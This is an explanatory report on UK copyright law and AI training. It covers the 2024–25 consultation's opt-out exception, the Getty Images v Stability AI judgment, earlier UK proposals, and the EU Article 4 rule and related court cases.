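# The UK's 2024–25 consultation on an opt-out copyright exception for AI training

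## What does UK copyright law say about training AI?

On 17 December 2024 the UK government opened a ten-week consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence. Its preferred plan would have let anyone copy works to which they had lawful access to train AI, unless the right holder had opted out. A right holder is whoever owns or controls the copyright in a work, which may be the author but is often a publisher, a record label or a picture agency. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the plan. In March 2026 the government said in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it no longer preferred the plan. The law it had meant to change therefore remains in place.

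### What copyright protects

The main statute is the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, or CDPA. Section 16 reserves certain acts to the right holder, including copying the work, distributing copies to the public, performing it in public and putting it online. Anyone else needs permission, usually a licence, unless an exception in the law allows the use without it. The UK has exceptions for purposes such as quotation, news reporting and teaching, and most are narrow.

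Copyright protects the way an author has expressed something, but not facts, ideas or methods, which anyone may use. A journalist may repeat the facts in a rival's article but not copy its wording. Copyright covers software, academic papers, private letters and holiday photographs as well as art and literature, and one item can be subject to several rights. For example, the composer, lyricist and performers of a pop song and the producer of the recording may all hold separate rights in it. A developer who gathers billions of items from the web will inevitably gather protected ones.

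The distinction between expression and information only partly helps AI developers, because software cannot learn from a photograph without first having a copy of it, and copying needs permission even when the copier wants only the information. Google told the consultation that generative models are "not databases or information retrieval systems" but networks that store "learned relationships" between pieces of input. If that is right, a model takes from a photograph only what nobody owns, but developers still need a copy of the photograph to train it. Much of the legal argument about training is therefore about the copies developers make while building a model. Whether the finished model is itself a copy is a separate question, and the outcome of the UK's one major court case depended on it.

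Section 17 defines copying a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work as "reproducing the work in any material form", which includes storing it electronically in any medium. Copies count even if they are transient, or incidental to some other use of the work.

### One photograph's route into a model

The fullest public account of these copies in a UK case is in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a judgment on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Take a photograph on the website of Getty Images, an agency that licenses pictures. Its route into the model ran roughly like this:

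1. **Listing.** LAION, a German non-profit, filtered a public archive of web pages into a dataset of 5.85 billion entries. Each entry pairs the web address of an image with its caption. The dataset contains no pictures, so whoever passes it on hands over links. Whether supplying links in the UK can infringe depends on a different rule (section 20, on communicating works to the public).
2. **Download.** To train on the photograph, a developer has to fetch it from its address. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said the process involved storing a copy of every image on Amazon's cloud servers. This is the plainest section 17 copy in the whole sequence.
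3. **Pre-processing.** Developers remove duplicates and unwanted material and put the rest into a standard format. Stable Diffusion also used a network called an autoencoder, which compresses each picture into a shorter set of numbers describing its main features.
4. **Training.** The processors retrieved the photograph and held a temporary copy in memory. Software added random noise to the compressed version, and the model tried to predict that noise. An algorithm then adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that the next prediction would be slightly better. The cycle ran through all the images in small batches, sometimes more than once.
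5. **Release.** Stability published the weights. The photographs stayed behind.

A language model is trained on text in the same way. The developer must first download the text. Software then splits it into short units and turns them into numbers, and the model learns by predicting missing or following words.

The download and the temporary copy in memory both fall within section 17. The compressed version is harder to classify. It is a copy, whatever form it is stored in, if it preserves the author's creative expression. The UK government gave the example of a drawing of a cartoon mouse. Ears and whiskers are generic, but the particular way an artist shapes and combines them is not, so a compressed file that keeps that combination is still a copy of the drawing. The government says it is "a matter of debate" whether the representations used in AI training keep enough of a work's creative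 expression to count as copies.

Professor Brox, an expert witness in the Getty case, pointed out that the full LAION dataset takes up about 220 terabytes with its images downloaded, while the weights of the first Stable Diffusion models fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file. Stability's models drew on subsets of LAION with about 3 billion entries, so the file has room for roughly one byte per picture, which is too little to store the training set.

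The model can hold some of its training data, though. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on, chiefly where the same picture appeared many times in the training data. Engineers call this memorisation and try to avoid it. In a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court treated song lyrics in a chatbot's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. The size argument is good evidence about a typical photograph but weak evidence about a famous one.

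Two later steps come up throughout the debate. *Fine-tuning* means training a general model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as case law for a legal research tool. *Retrieval-augmented generation* means connecting a model to an outside source, such as a company's records or the web, which it searches for material to use in its answer. Either can involve new section 17 copies. These steps matter in the UK because few of the largest models are developed there, but many British start-ups adapt other developers' models. A small firm fine-tuning on a specialist dataset is also less able to move the work abroad, so UK law is more likely to apply to it.

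### The two exceptions developers have invoked

Copying without a licence is lawful if an exception covers it, and AI developers have pointed to two.

Section 29A, in force since 2014, is the UK's copyright exception for text and data mining. Text and data mining (data mining, for short) is the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns, trends and other information, and the consultation treated AI training as one use of it. The Intellectual Property Office's official guidance, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), gives the main conditions. The researcher must already have the right to read the work ("lawful access"), so a university still has to pay for its journal subscriptions. The copying must be for computational analysis in non-commercial research. Under these conditions, the exception covers any copyright material, and a publisher cannot use a contract term to stop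 the copying. Publishers may protect the security and stability of their networks, but not in a way that unreasonably restricts data mining. The statute also requires the researcher to acknowledge the source where practicable, and to get permission before passing the copies on or using them for another purpose.

A company training a model to sell cannot rely on section 29A, which covers only non-commercial research. The law is less clear about projects that combine academic and commercial work. Stable Diffusion grew out of academic research in Munich and Heidelberg, and the researchers trained the first public version on servers that Stability AI provided. Section 29A regulates the copies that researchers make, but it does not specify what happens when a business later exploits a model trained on those copies.

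Section 28A, the exception for temporary copies, has no bar on commercial use. Its familiar application is the copy of a web page that a browser keeps while somebody reads it. All of these conditions have to be met:

- the copy is transient or incidental;
- making it is an integral and essential part of a technological process;
- its only purpose is to enable either a lawful use of the work or its transmission across a network by an intermediary;
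- it has no economic significance of its own.

The section also leaves out computer programs and databases altogether, which makes it useless for training on code.

A developer's best case under section 28A is for the copy held in a processor's memory during training, which may last only moments. The exception fits the downloaded copy much less well. By Stability's account, the images stayed in cloud storage and the processors retrieved them during each iteration, so it is hard to call those copies transient. The two sides would disagree most over the "lawful use" condition. A developer can argue that the use is lawful because copyright does not forbid extracting unprotected patterns from a work. A right holder can answer that the use consists of unlicensed copying on an industrial scale, and that copies used to build a commercial product plainly have economic significance. The law firm Penningtons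 Manches Cooper's *Copyright and AI* calls the status of such short-lived training copies a "legal grey area", which seems fair for the copies in memory. But a developer needs a licence or an exception for every copy, and one unlicensed download is enough to infringe. No UK court has yet ruled on how section 28A applies to AI training.

On the ordinary reading of the law, a company needs licences to train a commercial model in the UK on protected works. The UK government places the country among those with "greater protections for right holders, and less flexibility for AI developers".

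### Why the place of training matters

Copyright is territorial, so UK law normally applies only to copying that happens in the UK. If a company in California downloads a British photographer's pictures onto American servers and trains a model there, US law determines whether it has infringed copyright. The photographer's nationality makes no difference, nor does the model's later use by people in Britain.

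Large AI firms told the consultation that they train their large general-purpose models, known as foundation models, outside the UK and usually in the United States. There they rely on *fair use*, a defence that US courts assess case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. How far fair use covers AI training is unsettled, and more than 70 AI copyright cases have reportedly begun in US courts. The EU and Japan have data mining exceptions that allow some commercial training under certain conditions.

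The strict UK rule therefore mainly affects developers that cannot train elsewhere. Large developers can choose where to train based on copyright law, computing capacity and energy prices. Small companies may lack the resources to research and comply with another country's law. Right holders have strong rights in the UK, but these do not cover most of the training they object to.

### Secondary infringement

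Someone who imports infringing goods into the UK may be liable for *secondary infringement* even if the copying happened abroad, as with pirated books printed overseas. Section 22 of the CDPA covers importing, and section 23 covers possessing, selling or distributing in the course of business. Both apply to "an article" that is an "infringing copy" of a work, and only if the person knows or has reason to believe that it is one.

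Under Section 27, an article made abroad and imported into the UK is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This clearly covers pirated books, but it is not obvious whether it covers an AI model, a question that mattered a great deal to Getty Images.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty issued its claim in January 2023, alleging that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures without consent and trained Stable Diffusion on them. Stability accepted that at least some images from Getty's websites had been used in the training. The case came to trial in June 2025 before Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, and by then many people expected it to decide whether training on unlicensed works infringes UK copyright.

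Getty Images v Stability AI did not decide whether training an AI model infringes UK copyright, because Getty dropped that claim. Shortly before closing submissions, Getty acknowledged that it had no evidence of training in the UK. Stability had always said that the training took place on cloud servers elsewhere. Getty also dropped its claim that images generated by the model infringed its copyright, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Its database rights claim ended with the other two. The remaining claims were for trade mark infringement, passing off and secondary copyright infringement. The trade mark claim, which concerned Getty watermarks appearing in generated images, succeeded in part.

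In its secondary infringement claim, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy under section 27 because they were an article, making them had involved copying its pictures, and this would have been infringement had it happened in the UK. It did not say that the model contained any of its pictures. Stability replied that an article has to be a physical object, and that something cannot be an infringing copy unless it is a copy.

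The High Court gave judgment on 4 November 2025 and accepted Getty's first point, that an electronic copy can be an "article". Parliament wrote the CDPA when data was stored on floppy disks and magnetic tape, but the judge held that courts should read it in the light of later technology. Section 17 covers storage in "any medium", which she read as now including the cloud. If electronic copies could never be articles, authors would lose protection whenever people traded their work in purely electronic form. She also found that downloading the model to a computer in the UK counted as importing it, and that there had been many such downloads, perhaps millions.

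Getty lost on the second point, and so lost the claim. Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held data from a computer game for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case ruled that the chip was an infringing copy, but only while it contained the data. Getty argued from this that an article's status depends on how it is made, not on what it contains afterwards. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled instead that an article that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy. The chip had briefly contained one, but the weights of Stable Diffusion never had, because they were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

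Getty had also warned that this reading would let companies infringe copyright abroad and then bring the resulting models into the UK. The judge answered that if a model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have meant the import rules to cover it. That reply is circular, so her case rests on the word "copy" and on *Sony v Ball*, while Getty's rests on the word "making". Both words are in section 27, and its drafters in 1988 may not have imagined a product that is made using copies but doesn't contain any.

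The ruling is narrower than some of the reaction to it suggested. It depends on Getty's concession that the weights held no copies, and on the absence of any evidence that the model had memorised one of Getty's works. A claimant who could show memorisation might win, as the UK government has acknowledged. The judge also did not decide whether training in the UK would infringe copyright, and she had this stated in the court's order when Getty sought permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. However, the law firm CMS reports that she formally dismissed Getty's abandoned claims rather than leaving them open, because Getty had "fought to closing submissions and then abandoned" them.

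In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks (Popple and Acton, 2026). She said the secondary infringement point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025). If Getty's reading prevails, a company that trains a model abroad on unlicensed works and then offers it for download in the UK could be liable, even if the training was lawful where it took place. Section 27 would then require the courts to decide whether the same training would have infringed copyright in the UK, a question they did not have to answer after Getty dropped its training claim.

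Even a victory for Getty would mainly affect models that people download, and would matter much less for a chatbot that runs on a foreign company's own servers. Stability also offered Stable Diffusion through a website, DreamStudio, which ran the model on servers outside the UK and sent users only the images. Getty accepted that nobody imports anything in that case, and the judge held that remote services of this kind could never amount to secondary infringement.

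The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. In the week of the hearing, Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty would ask the court to find Stability liable for infringing its copyright in the UK.

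## What did the consultation propose, and why?

The government had already suggested an opt-out exception in 2021. It then chose a plan more generous to AI developers, but abandoned that plan when the creative industries protested. CMS counts the December 2024 paper as the third UK consultation on AI and intellectual property in five years.

### The plan of 2022

The series began in 2020 with a general call for views, which took in patents, trade marks and trade secrets as well as copyright. In October 2021 came the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, a ten-week consultation with four alternatives to leaving the law on data mining as it was:

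- Option 1: better licensing, for example through model licences and codes of practice.
- Option 2: an extension of section 29A to commercial research and to databases.
- Option 3: a new exception for data mining for any purpose, with an opt-out, along the lines of one the EU had recently introduced.
- Option 4: a new exception for any purpose, with no opt-out.

On 28 June 2022 the Conservative government chose option 4, the most permissive, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *UKIPO proposes new permissive exception for commercial text and data mining*. It would have let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it, for profit or otherwise. Right holders could still have charged for access to their works, but according to the UK government's press release, *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, they could no longer "charge extra specifically for the ability to mine them". A newspaper could have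 kept its archive behind a paywall, but an AI company with a subscription could have trained on the whole archive, and any AI company could have trained on articles that were free to read. The newspaper could not have banned mining in its terms and conditions. The IPKat's *UK Government will introduce a new text and data mining copyright exception* (2022) warned that the change might hurt businesses that had begun to sell licences for data.

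The government's main reason was that permission was hard to get. Users of data mining had complained that licensing was "costly and unworkable" when a project used works from many right holders, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception*. Ministers also wanted to use the UK's post-Brexit freedom to write its own copyright law, and hoped that doing so would attract AI developers. Research libraries and the chair of the government's AI Council welcomed the plan.

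The evidence for a broad exception, the most far-reaching option on the list, was thin. Respondents supplied no figures on licensing. Bosher (2023), in a policy brief for Brunel University, counted only 13 responses out of 88 in favour of a broad exception, mostly from researchers, libraries and archives. That count may slightly understate the support. The consultation also covered patents, and the Intellectual Property Office's *Artificial Intelligence and IP* lists the pharmaceutical sector and the legal profession among the respondents, so some of the 88 may not have commented on data mining.

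### Withdrawal, and a code that nobody agreed

The creative industries objected strongly. The chief executive of the trade body UK Music said in *Cross-Party MPs Support Against Copyright Exception Leads To Key Ministerial Announcement* (2023) that the whole music industry had united against the plan. In November 2022 the science minister, George Freeman, acknowledged the creative sector's concerns in a written answer to Parliament, *Copyright* (2022). On 1 February 2023 he told MPs that the government would not go ahead with the plan.

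Freeman blamed the failure partly on timing and said one lesson was "to try not to legislate in periods of political turmoil". He also told MPs that the proposals had come out after he left the government, but the June 2022 press release quotes him, as the minister responsible, praising them.

In his speech, Freeman also described what he thought a better plan would need. Researchers had told the Intellectual Property Office that they could negotiate with a known right holder, such as a university, but often could not find out whom to ask about material on the open web. Some creators did not want their work used at all, while others wanted to license it and be paid. Freeman said people needed to be able "to just opt out" and also to license. A Labour government proposed something similar 22 months later.

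The Conservatives first tried a voluntary code of practice. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended that the government clarify how intellectual property law applies to generative AI. The government agreed in March 2023 and promised a code by that summer (the law firm Osborne Clarke, *UK AI and copyright voluntary code of practice dropped*, 2024). In May, Freeman confirmed in another written answer, *Copyright* (2023), that the code would replace the broad exception.

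The UK government's *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* says the code was meant to make data mining licences easier to get. Computer Weekly reported that an AI firm that signed up could expect right holders to offer it a reasonable licence in return. Talks began in June 2023, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright or AI code*, and had failed by early February 2024. Pinsent Masons quotes the government's admission that the working group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code".

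A voluntary code was probably the wrong way to settle this dispute. Its main attraction for developers was a licence, but some of them maintained that UK law already allowed them to train without one. Right holders maintained that unlicensed training was infringement, and wanted to know what developers had already copied. Neither side had much reason to compromise while it believed the law supported its position.

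### The December 2024 paper

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and inherited the problem. On 17 December it published *Copyright and AI: Consultation* (CP 1205), a command paper, which is a document that ministers formally present to Parliament. According to *Copyright and artificial intelligence*, the progress statement that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a year later, the department issued the consultation jointly with the Intellectual Property Office, which is one of its agencies, and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which looks after the creative industries. The paper contained 47 questions, and respondents had until 25 February 2025 to answer as many or as few as they liked.

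In the foreword, ministers wrote that the status quo "cannot continue" because it was failing both the creative and AI industries. Right holders found it hard to control or get paid for the use of their works in training, not least because developers disclosed so little about what they had used. Developers faced legal risks that discouraged investment. These risks fell on small British firms, while the leading developers trained their models abroad, where UK copyright law did not apply.

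The government was unwilling to leave the matter to the courts. The Getty case had not yet come to trial, and ministers doubted that litigation would bring certainty "in a timely fashion, or, potentially, at all". They were right about the Getty case, in which the training claim never reached judgment.

This diagnosis mixes two problems, unclear law and strict law. The government complained that UK law was unclear, but also that developers preferred countries with "clearer or more permissive rules". Parliament could clarify the law either for or against developers, but only a looser rule would address strictness. The American example suggests that strictness matters more. Fair use is unclear, and the Intellectual Property Office's *Summary assessment of options*, an annex to the paper, described it as "subject to ongoing litigation". Developers still train in the US, though not only because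 of its copyright law.

Ministers stressed that they wanted both the creative and AI industries to grow. They put the creative industries' contribution to the economy at £124.8 billion a year, and cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. These figures cover the entire creative sector and the use of AI across the whole economy, so they do not measure the economic effect of changing copyright law. The government asked respondents for evidence on that effect.

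The government said it would judge every option against three objectives:

- Control: right holders should be able to decide whether developers train on their works, and to charge for a licence.
- Access: developers should be able to use large volumes of online content for training "easily, lawfully and without infringing copyright".
- Transparency: the law should be clear, and there should be more openness about the works that go into models and about what comes out of them.

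Control and access conflict, because developers cannot use works that right holders withhold. The word "easily" matters because a developer with a licence for every work would have lawful access, but might have to negotiate with thousands of people to get it. Easy access is therefore hard to achieve if a licence is always required, and right holders can hardly have control if one never is. The objectives thus favoured a compromise before the government had compared the options.

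### The four options

The options differ mainly in whether a company could train a commercial model in the UK on protected works without a licence:

| Option | Could a company train without a licence? |
|---|---|
| 0. Do nothing | Disputed, but on the ordinary reading of the law, no |
| 1. Licensing in all cases | No |
| 2. Broad exception | Yes |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | Yes, unless the right holder had reserved their rights |

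Question 1 in the paper was whether respondents agreed that option 3 was the most likely to meet the objectives. Only then did question 2 ask which option they preferred. (These were questions 4 and 5 on the online form, the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, which used a different numbering.)

#### Option 0: do nothing

Option 0 would leave copyright law unchanged. The government gave almost no arguments for it. It said right holders would still struggle to enforce their rights, and developers would still face legal risks, which affect small firms and new entrants most.

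The best argument for option 0, leaving the law unchanged, is that the courts might eventually clarify it. The Intellectual Property Office argued that this would take years, and that a ruling would probably help one side at the other's expense because Parliament had never designed the existing law to balance the two. A court also could not create a general duty on developers to disclose their training data. According to the annex, the government had already rejected option 0 but still invited views on it.

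#### Option 1: require a licence in all cases

Option 1 would have confirmed in law the right holders' view that training on copyright works in the UK requires an express licence. Parliament might have narrowed existing exceptions to make this clear. The bigger change was that a company offering its AI in the UK would have needed licences even if it had trained the model abroad, which would have closed the territorial gap in UK copyright law.

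The government accepted that option 1 would give right holders more control and a clear route to payment. The option could also have included transparency duties. But the government objected that stricter rules than those in the US or the EU would make the UK a less attractive place to develop AI models, and investment would fall. Developers might then buy no more licences than before, so creators could end up with stronger rights but little extra income.

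Ministers worried that foreign models trained under looser rules might be hard to keep out of the UK market. They also worried that developers might withhold their most capable models from the UK, which would harm the businesses and consumers who wanted them. Either would be a serious problem, but the government did not quantify these risks or the chance that developers would pay for licences to keep their British customers. Its case against option 1 was plausible, but it rested on an untested guess about how companies would react.

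#### Option 2: a broad exception

Option 2 returned to the government's 2022 approach. It would have let developers mine copyright works for any purpose without permission, "subject to few or no restrictions". The government expected this to improve access to training material and attract investment. But right holders could not have refused this use or charged for it, and ministers thought the change was highly likely to hold back the creative and media industries.

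The government has pointed to precedents in three countries, whose rules work quite differently. The consultation paper named Singapore as a country that expressly allows data mining, and the US as one that allows it where the use is fair. In 2021 the government had compared a broad exception to Japan's law, and Freeman cited Japan in his speech to MPs.

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has an exception for "computational data analysis", which covers commercial as well as academic work. The user must have lawful access to the material and may not use the copies for other purposes. Contracts cannot override the exception.

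Japan has allowed some data mining for more than a decade, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *UK Government announces new copyright exception for commercial text and data mining*. Its current rule covers what Reed Smith's *The UK's AI strategy* calls "non-enjoyment" purposes. The idea is that copyright should control uses in which somebody enjoys the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work, such as reading a novel, but not uses such as running software over the novel to count how often words occur together. The exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the right holder's interests.

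American fair use has no special rule for data mining. US courts are more willing to accept copying that is "transformative", which broadly means that it gives the material a new purpose or character. A developer may find out whether its training qualifies only by being sued. The British government recognised that adopting this approach would leave right holders some power to refuse and to license, but only if they could afford litigation. The annex added that fair use favours large firms because they can better afford litigation, and that it could never provide complete clarity.

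So none of these countries offers quite the unrestricted exception that option 2 described. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP and former chair of the Commons culture committee, had made a similar objection to the 2022 plan, telling Freeman that other countries had exceptions but "none is as wide". That is debatable for Singapore, whose exception, like the 2022 plan, depends on lawful access and overrides contracts. Collins argued more convincingly that Singapore had less to lose, since it is not a net exporter of music and does not have a creative economy on the British scale. Freeman had claimed only that the foreign rules were all wider than the UK's, which is true. The precedents support some loosening of UK law, but they only weakly support an exception with no restrictions.

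The government also thought that option 2, depending on its breadth, might be difficult to reconcile with the UK's treaty obligations. The Berne Convention and the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, among other treaties, limit how far a country can cut back authors' rights. Broadly, an exception must apply only to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the right holder. Bosher argued that a broad exception would breach international law.

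The contrary argument is that the treaties do not restrict data mining, because it takes information from works and copyright has never protected information. A Wolters Kluwer commentary on the 2022 plan found the arguments on this side strong and called the plan "commendable". But it was published before ChatGPT was released, when few developers were buying licences to train on creative works. Some now do, which makes it easier to argue that free copying conflicts with a normal way of exploiting those works.

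#### Option 3: an exception with an opt-out

The government preferred Option 3, which would let developers train on any material they could lawfully access, for any purpose, unless the right holder had expressly reserved their rights. In that case, the developer would need a licence. The EU already had a similar rule, so many developers and right holders knew how it worked and had to comply with it anyway.

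Ministers called this a balance because it would sort works into two groups. Right holders who cared about training, such as news publishers, would opt out and sell licences. Developers would be free to use everything else, which the government expected to be "usually lower value" material, without having to search for millions of owners who might never answer. If this worked as expected, creators would earn more from licensing and developers would have a reason to train in the UK.

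The government was borrowing the EU's model, but acknowledged that EU practice on machine-readable opt-outs was inconsistent and that it was "unclear to what extent" the EU rule had led to more licensing. The uncertainty about licensing is awkward, because extra licensing was the main benefit option 3 offered creators.

The claim that option 3 would give right holders "enhanced control" also depends on the baseline. Under current UK law, photographers have the right to refuse without doing anything. Option 3 would give them less control than that, because they would lose the right unless they opted out. The government was comparing option 3 with existing practice, in which developers trained abroad on British works and photographers had little prospect of stopping them. An opt-out that developers respected would improve on that situation.

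The right starting point depends on whether option 3 would have changed where companies train their models. The government believed the exception would draw training to the UK and bring it under UK law. If large developers stayed in the US, a British opt-out would not have bound them any more than British copyright does now. Right holders would then have given up their automatic protection against firms training in the UK and received little in return. The government recognised part of this problem, asking in questions 24 and 25 how to persuade developers to follow UK law and whether the status of models trained abroad needed clarification.

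#### The promise attached to option 3

Under option 3, the exception would come with "robust measures" on transparency and the reservation of rights. Developers would have to be open about the works they trained on, and creators would need simple ways to opt out, individually or through a collective body. The government wrote that it "would not introduce an exception without" these measures.

The government conceded in the paper that existing opt-out tools had "significant technical limitations". Many creators could not yet reserve their rights in a way that every developer would recognise. On a strict reading, the exception could not yet be introduced. The government suggested that the measures could take effect once "effective, proportionate, and accessible" technology was in place.

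The consultation did not specify who would decide that the technology was good enough, what test they would apply, or whether Parliament might pass the exception first and bring it into force later. Right holders had to trust that a future minister, under pressure to attract AI investment, would not declare the tools ready too soon. Developers had the opposite worry, that unfinished standards could delay the exception for years. The government also left open whether transparency and compliance with opt-outs would need new regulation, and asked about both (questions 10, 11 and 22).

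### Other matters in the paper

The final part dealt with AI output. UK law protects *computer-generated works*, meaning literary, dramatic, musical or artistic works with no human author, for 50 years. The government preferred to abolish this protection unless respondents could show that it did some good (questions 30 to 37). It favoured labelling AI output but saw practical difficulties, such as how to label a real photograph retouched with AI (questions 40 to 42). It also asked for evidence about *digital replicas*, or deepfakes, which realistically imitate a person's voice or appearance (questions 43 and 44). Some performers wanted a new "personality right" against such replicas, but the government made no specific proposal.

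## How would the opt-out exception have worked in law?

The Government published no draft legislation with the consultation. Its paper described option 3 in a list of four features (paragraph 75 of the online version) and a few paragraphs on what an opt-out would do.

### The four conditions

The current exception for data mining, section 29A, covers only non-commercial research. Option 3 would have removed that limit for works whose owners had not opted out, allowing data mining for any purpose. It would have covered much more than chatbots and image generators. The government's examples were software that looks for new drugs and software that recognises music or images, which right holders use to find pirated copies. Unless the system let people choose between uses, an opt-out would have applied to every purpose, so an illustrator who objected only to image generators might have withdrawn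 her work from piracy detection as well.

Non-commercial researchers could presumably have kept using section 29A, which has no opt-out. The government asked whether that exception was still fit for purpose (question 28) but did not propose to repeal it.

The **lawful access** condition covered works "made available on the internet" and works supplied under a contract, such as a subscription. A publisher that charged for access could therefore have included the value of data mining in its price, even without opting out.

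The government did not say who must have made the work available, so it was unclear whether the exception would have covered a novel that a pirate site, rather than its author, had put online. Developers have used such material. Books3, a collection of pirated books, was part of the Pile, a popular training dataset. Singapore's exception also requires lawful access, but the UK government noted in its March 2026 report that a developer there may use an infringing copy if it did not know the copy was infringing. The British wording could have led to the same result or a stricter one.

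The exception would have applied only where right holders had not reserved their rights, or opted out. For works online, the government wanted them to opt out in formats that software can detect and act on ("machine-readable" formats), and wanted these standardised as far as possible.

**Transparency.** The government wrote that the exception "would apply only where" access was lawful and the right holder had not opted out, but said more loosely that transparency would "underpin" it. Under that wording, a developer that failed to disclose its sources might have kept the exception and faced a separate penalty. Making disclosure a condition would have been much harsher, because one incomplete disclosure could have turned billions of lawful copies into infringements.

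### What the exception left alone

The exception would have covered copying, which data mining involves, but not communicating a work to the public, which is a separate restricted act under section 20 of the CDPA. A company that had lawfully downloaded a million photographs for training could not have posted them online for other developers.

The exception would not have excused infringing output. Output infringes copyright if it reproduces a "substantial part" of a protected work without permission, and the government thought both the user and the provider could be liable, depending on the circumstances. A photographer who had not opted out could still have sued over a generated image that copied her picture.

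Sections 22 and 23, on importing and dealing in infringing copies, would also have stayed in force, but the exception would have changed their effect. Liability for an imported model depends on whether making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Under option 3, it would have infringed only if the model was trained on reserved works.

How much the opt-out would have helped right holders against models trained abroad depends on the Getty litigation. If Getty is right that a model can be an infringing copy even when it doesn't contain a copy of the work, a British opt-out would have given right holders some protection against models trained in California and offered for download in the UK. On the High Court's reading, it would have protected them only if the model had memorised the work. The government had no settled position on foreign models when it proposed the opt-out.

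### The European model

The government based option 3 on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. Margoni and Kretschmer note that Article 4 was added quite late, after a proposal from the Dutch delegation. Article 3 already provided a data mining exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and right holders cannot opt out of it.

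Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the right holder has expressly reserved the use. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" that analyses digital text and data to generate information. The directive became law three years before ChatGPT appeared, and people have argued ever since about whether its definition of mining covers training a generative model.

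Member states had to write the article into their own law. Germany's version, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*, makes a reservation for an online work effective only if the reservation is machine-readable. It also requires the miner to delete its copies once it no longer needs them for mining, a rule that was not in the British list of features.

The UK plan differed from Article 4 in two other ways. The government wanted "accepted" formats for opting out, so that a court would not have to decide whether a notice was good enough. It also promised to introduce transparency measures along with the exception, whereas the EU added its rules on training data later, in the AI Act.

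Paul Keller (2025), responding for the Open Future Foundation in *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, said option 3 was the most likely to meet the government's objectives and called the EU approach "a sensible balance".

### What the courts have made of Article 4

In the most developed case, *Kneschke v LAION*, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit whose dataset of image links Stability AI used. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website whose terms prohibited automated downloading (Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*).

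The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It doubted that LAION could also have used the general exception, because it thought the agency's opt-out was probably valid. The opt-out was in ordinary prose, but the court suggested that prose could count as machine-readable if software could detect it.

The Higher Regional Court upheld the result on 10 December 2025 but disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the court held that both exceptions protected LAION, because a reservation in natural language was not machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made the copy. Software had to be able to interpret the reservation as well as find it, according to Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training*, and Kneschke had not shown that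 software could do this. The court allowed a further appeal, and the case is pending at the German Federal Court of Justice.

The Hamburg ruling supports AI developers less than it appears to. The court ruled only on the steps before training and deliberately left open whether the exception covers training a generative model. LAION could also rely on the research exception, which would not normally be available to a company selling a model.

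Other courts have set different standards for opt-outs. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes two rulings, neither of them about AI training. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a scraping ban written in a policy on a public web page as a valid opt-out. A publisher with the same notice on its Danish and German sites might therefore have opted out in one country but not the other.

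In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court applied a different limit to the data mining exception. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court distinguished between assembling training data, training the model and using it later. It held that the exception did not cover lyrics memorised in the model. On this view, developers may copy a song to analyse it, but the resulting model may not store it.

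#### The case at the EU Court of Justice

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google used articles from its news sites to train the Gemini chatbot and in the chatbot's answers to users. The Budapest court hearing the case asked, among other things, whether training involves copying and whether Article 4 permits it. The Budapest Court of Appeal had already treated large-scale scraping and indexing of websites as data mining under Article 4, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

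On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges before they rule, concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that the questions about training were hypothetical and that the court should not answer them. According to the CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publisher's right covers.

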